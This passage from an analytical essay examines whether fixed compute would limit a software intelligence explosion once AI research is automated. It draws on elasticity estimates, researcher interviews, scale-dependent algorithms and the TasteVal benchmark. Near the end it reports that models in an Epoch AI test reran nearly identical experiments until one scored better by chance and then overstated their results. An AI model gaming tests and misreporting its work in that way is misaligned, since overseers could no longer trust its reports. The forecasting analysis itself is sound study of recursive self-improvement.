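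The ratio is doubtful even for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took under 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, which implies that everything else took more than nine times as much, although the estimate and the ratio may be based on different definitions of training. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

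Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, and the near-frontier estimate of σ does stay close to zero or below it. The estimate with raw compute is less stable. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, when compute prices are calculated differently. A σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which is inside Davidson's preferred range. With equal weights, it would allow progress to become up to about 300 times faster.

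### What AI researchers expect

Another approach is to ask AI researchers, as Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) did. Interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which makes 900 times as much research labour. The copies had their own compute, and compute for experiments kept growing at its recent rate, so the two did not compete for chips.

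Most of the five said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog. They expected overall AI progress to be 2 to 20 times faster, with one estimating that ten years of progress would take four or five years and another that sixty years of progress would take three. They disagreed most about how much better experiments could get. Estimates of the gain from better design ranged from 10% to a factor of five, and one researcher's gut reaction was that near-optimal choices wouldn't be much better than those competent researchers already make.

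Davidson and Thomas Houlden use these answers in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The typical estimate for overall progress was a factor of 5, which they convert to 10 for software by assuming that software accounts for half of all progress. When the interviewees estimated each source of improvement separately, the combined figure was 28. In the formula with equal weights, a speed of 10 from 900 times the labour corresponds to ρ = −0.2, and a speed of 28 to a ρ just below 0. The same five people's answers therefore support both ends of Davidson's range, depending on how the interviewers asked the question. The group was also small, came from the interviewers' professional networks, and was probably inclined to expect fast progress.

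Davidson and Houlden's forecast holds experimental compute constant and allows for its scarcity in two places:

- **The initial jump.** They assume that full automation, again with 900 times the labour, makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research.** They start from an r of about 4, which includes gains in capability and from work after the main training. They lower it to 3 because experimental compute stops growing, and to 1.7 because researchers no longer get larger computers on which to discover new algorithms. A further reduction to 1.2 reflects the easy improvements that researchers will have used up before full automation.

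They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

The forecast assumes σ = 1, and small departures from that value matter more than Davidson's note suggests. With σ = 1 and equal weights, 1% more labour always adds 0.5% to research effort. At ρ = −0.2, the gain is only about 0.2% once labour has grown 900-fold, which cuts the median r from 1.2 to about 0.5. At ρ = −0.1, r would be about 0.8. In both cases, the company would still get its large initial jump, but progress would then slow down. So within most of Davidson's preferred range, compute limits would prevent further acceleration as soon as research was automated, unless r was well above the median.

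### Measuring substitution directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of historical data will add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each improves the software. Randomisation would avoid a problem with the historical data, in which compute, staff and training runs all grew together, making their effects hard to separate.

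To estimate σ, such a trial would have to vary labour as well as compute. If the two are complements (σ below 1), doubling labour should bring a larger percentage gain to teams with plenty of compute than to teams with little. At σ = 1 the gain should be the same for both, and above 1 it should be larger for the teams with little compute. The trial would also need to cover a wide range of compute-to-labour ratios, or it would have the same extrapolation problem that Davidson sees in the manufacturing estimates.

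Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run randomised trials. A year later they co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive and still lists σ among the missing numbers. It suggests randomising both labour and compute, using AI agents as a cheaper stand-in for human researchers, or asking research managers how they would trade one input for the other. AI agents would make it affordable to give one team a hundred times as much labour as another. But a trial with small models could miss a shortage of near-frontier experiments. Ho and Whitfill note that testing ideas at full scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

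## Whether experiments and training can use less compute

When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Davidson therefore rejects the assumption behind the maximum speeds in his Forethought note, that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. Eth and Davidson imagine algorithms so efficient that a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which would let any researcher with a laptop run experiments at that scale.

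In the formula for research effort, algorithmic efficiency (A) would then multiply both inputs. Doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever the value of σ, so

F(A × K, A × L) = A × F(K, L)

If experiments also come to need less compute, research effort no longer has a maximum, because neither input stays fixed. With equal weights on researchers and experiments and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.714, a hundredfold gain in efficiency raises research effort only 3.9-fold if it multiplies researchers alone, but 100-fold if it multiplies experiments too. If researchers need a hundredth as much compute and experiments need a tenth as much, effort rises about 24-fold.

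Davidson put this argument to Whitfill and Wu, who had concluded that no value of r would be high enough for an explosion if σ is below 1. Whitfill then worked through a model in which experiments and automated researchers each have their own efficiency, and research improves both. If σ is below 1, the efficiency that improves more slowly limits overall progress, so an explosion requires r to exceed 1 for both. If σ is above 1, r needs to exceed 1 for only one of them. Whitfill accepted that an explosion is possible even when researchers and experiments are complements.

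Automated researchers and experiments may not become more efficient together. Most experiments train models, while automated researchers run on models that are already trained, so a faster way of running models might do little to reduce the compute experiments use. The compute used per experiment also has to fall faster than the number of experiments needed for each advance grows. If better algorithms have already been reducing the compute experiments need, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate understated how fast the price of compute fell. Correcting for this lowers their σ from 2.58 to 0.89, so the argument that removes the maximum also weakens the evidence that researchers can replace experiments.

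### Near-frontier experiments

Cheap experiments may be too small to be useful. Eth and Davidson concede that if the leading model were a GPT-12, experiments on GPT-3-sized models might teach researchers little, and they might need something like a GPT-10. Suppose a useful experiment needs at least 1% of the effective compute of the largest training run. Better algorithms increase the effective compute of experiments and of that run by the same factor:

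number of experiments = (A × experimental compute) ÷ (0.01 × A × training compute)

The two A's cancel, so a fixed stock of chips supports a fixed number of near-frontier experiments as long as the company keeps using its efficiency gains to train better models.

That number may be large. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Running 10^26 operations on H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, costs roughly $170 million if the chips run at 40% of peak speed and rent for $2.50 an hour each. Anthropic's estimated R&D compute spending for 2025 would have paid for more than 20 such runs, or over 2,000 experiments at 1% of the size, though millions of automated researchers would have to share them.

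Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips and the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. Davidson sees no sign of a slowdown, but growth in the number of researchers over the same period could have hidden one. At Anthropic, the number of possible near-frontier experiments may also have risen, if its final training runs have stayed modest while its stock of chips has grown. In that case, its recent progress is not evidence that research can do without such experiments.

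Kaplan's other remarks support both sides. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, but also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if compute now matters more for finding better algorithms than for making the final training run larger.

Davidson also doubts that experiments must be near frontier scale to be useful, because researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. That is good evidence that researchers can forecast how one method will perform at a larger scale. Choosing between two methods is harder, because their ranking may change with scale.

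A company could also stop making its models more capable for a while and train equally capable ones with less and less compute. Each near-frontier experiment would then need less compute too, so the company could run more of them. The gains could be fast. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. However, both estimates come from years when developers' compute was growing, and this strategy would increase the number of AI researchers before it made them more capable.

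### Algorithms that work best at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) strengthened the case against relying on small experiments. An earlier estimate was that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of that gain by removing modern improvements from small models. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain in efficiency, and adding published estimates for those they couldn't test brought the total to less than 100-fold.

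Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the design they replaced, at a range of sizes. Transformers were about eight times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. At 2023 compute budgets, the advantage would be about 350-fold, but this is a long extrapolation because the largest model in the experiment had only 29 million parameters. Transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against data account for 88% of the efficiency doublings that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

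If they are right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress came from growth in compute. A company that adopted Transformers and then trained larger ones would have kept recording efficiency gains over LSTMs without discovering anything new. Those gains would stop with a fixed stock of chips, so historical data would overstate r. This would also weaken Davidson's argument from the past decade, since growing compute could have kept measured progress high. Researchers limited to small experiments could also miss an advance like the Transformer, because an algorithm that helps large models may do nothing for small ones or even make them worse.

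But a frontier company's fixed stock of compute would be large. If its researchers discovered an algorithm as important as the Transformer, the company would immediately get the full benefit at its current scale, and would lose only the further benefit from adding compute. Finding the algorithm with few large experiments would be the harder part.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this kind of progress counts against an explosion but considers the effect small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so it adds little to the measured gain. The measurement interval is a guess, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the data. The argument also doesn't apply to Eth and Davidson's original range for r, which relies mostly on published data covering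 many years.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, where small-scale progress appears to have been faster. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 operations, which one H100 can complete in less than a day. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. Patel and Han measured performance on fairly easy benchmarks, so the gains may not carry over to frontier models.

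Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute. This assumption rules out an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips, so their model isn't independent evidence against one.

### How much compute better researchers save

Better researchers could also get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this with a compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute a human expert needs to reach a result divided by the compute a model needs to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours on a chip and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

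Their benchmark has eight tasks, which include choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist adversarial prompts. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on a single H100, not counting the model's thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and budget. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

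| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to best expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The newest models therefore reach the experts' results much sooner but don't get far beyond them. A software intelligence explosion would need researchers to keep improving on such results.

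Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether thinking can replace experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. This made the model 1.38 times as compute-efficient and raised the total cost of a run by 53%. The interval for the efficiency estimate is 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no improvement.

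At those prices, the extra thinking is a poor trade. The reported costs imply that it added roughly $140 to each run, while 38% more chip time would have cost about $38. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would use the same chips for thinking and for experiments, so a company would get more from running additional experiments unless thinking became several times cheaper. That is possible because customer prices include a profit margin, and in preliminary tests, better reuse of earlier computation cut the cost of the researcher model about fivefold without affecting its results. Thinking longer can also save time when experiments have to run one after another.

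A model that could predict an experiment's result wouldn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that the score won't change and the smallest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap in October 2030, which is much slower progress than a multiplier that doubles every three months.

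The tasks are easier than frontier research in that they use one chip, scoring usually takes under ten minutes, and someone else has already chosen the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop wasn't statistically significant and the experts had not worked under the same restriction. But an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, so the models might do better with a larger budget.

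If the trend carried over to frontier research, it would strengthen the feedback loop considerably. The multiplier now doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point is equivalent to about 15% more compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* left out this effect. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that including it would make progress self-sustaining in a fully automated company across most of the paper's range for the returns to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, this would hold only in the upper half of the range. If experiments also took more than about 30% of spending, it would not hold anywhere in the range. They call these results naive extrapolations.

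### Finding new methods

Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas, along with about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. But the human experts didn't invent anything on these tasks either, so the result doesn't distinguish the models from the experts.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to develop a new method for training a model after its initial training, using 3,000 GPU-hours. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

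Both models also wasted compute by repeating nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and then overstated their results. Newer models that probably knew the human method did better, but still did worse than that method. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments, even though it had a multiplier of 1.72 on TasteVal.

The test covers only one invention, so it can't establish how often AI would succeed at others. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also found no fundamentally new methods in its own autonomous research trials. AI therefore saves the most experimental compute when it tunes and combines known techniques. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the past gain in efficiency came from the switch to Transformers, a rarer kind of advance.

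### Training time

Even with plentiful experiments, months-long training runs could still hold progress back. Eth and Davidson reply that the runs can get shorter. If the first run takes time T and each run takes a fraction k of the time of the one before, the total is

T + kT + k²T + … = T/(1 − k)

If the first run takes two months, any number of runs would fit into eight months at k = 0.75, or into 20 months at k = 0.9. At k = 0.75, the ninth run would last about six days.

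On a fixed stock of chips, a shorter run does less computation, so the company has to use part of its efficiency gains to shorten runs. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain makes a run three times shorter and leaves a tenfold gain for a larger model. If efficiency only doubles between runs, cutting each run by a quarter gives the next model 1.5 times the effective training compute instead of twice as much. Cutting each run by half leaves none of the gain for greater capability. Shorter runs also give researchers less time to find each new gain, so an explosion requires r to stay above 1 while k stays below 1. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that it may be impossible to meet both conditions at once.

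A company can finish training sooner by moving chips from experiments to its final training runs. If those runs used a tenth of its yearly R&D compute, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024, using all its R&D chips would finish them in about five weeks. This assumes that training could spread efficiently across so many chips, and experiments would stop during the runs. Better prompting, new tools and short fine-tuning runs could also improve automated researchers between full training runs.

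Davidson estimated with a toy model that the need to retrain would make the time from full automation of AI research to strongly superhuman AI between one and three times as long. But the model assumes that each system can build on the training of the last, and starting from scratch each time would take longer.
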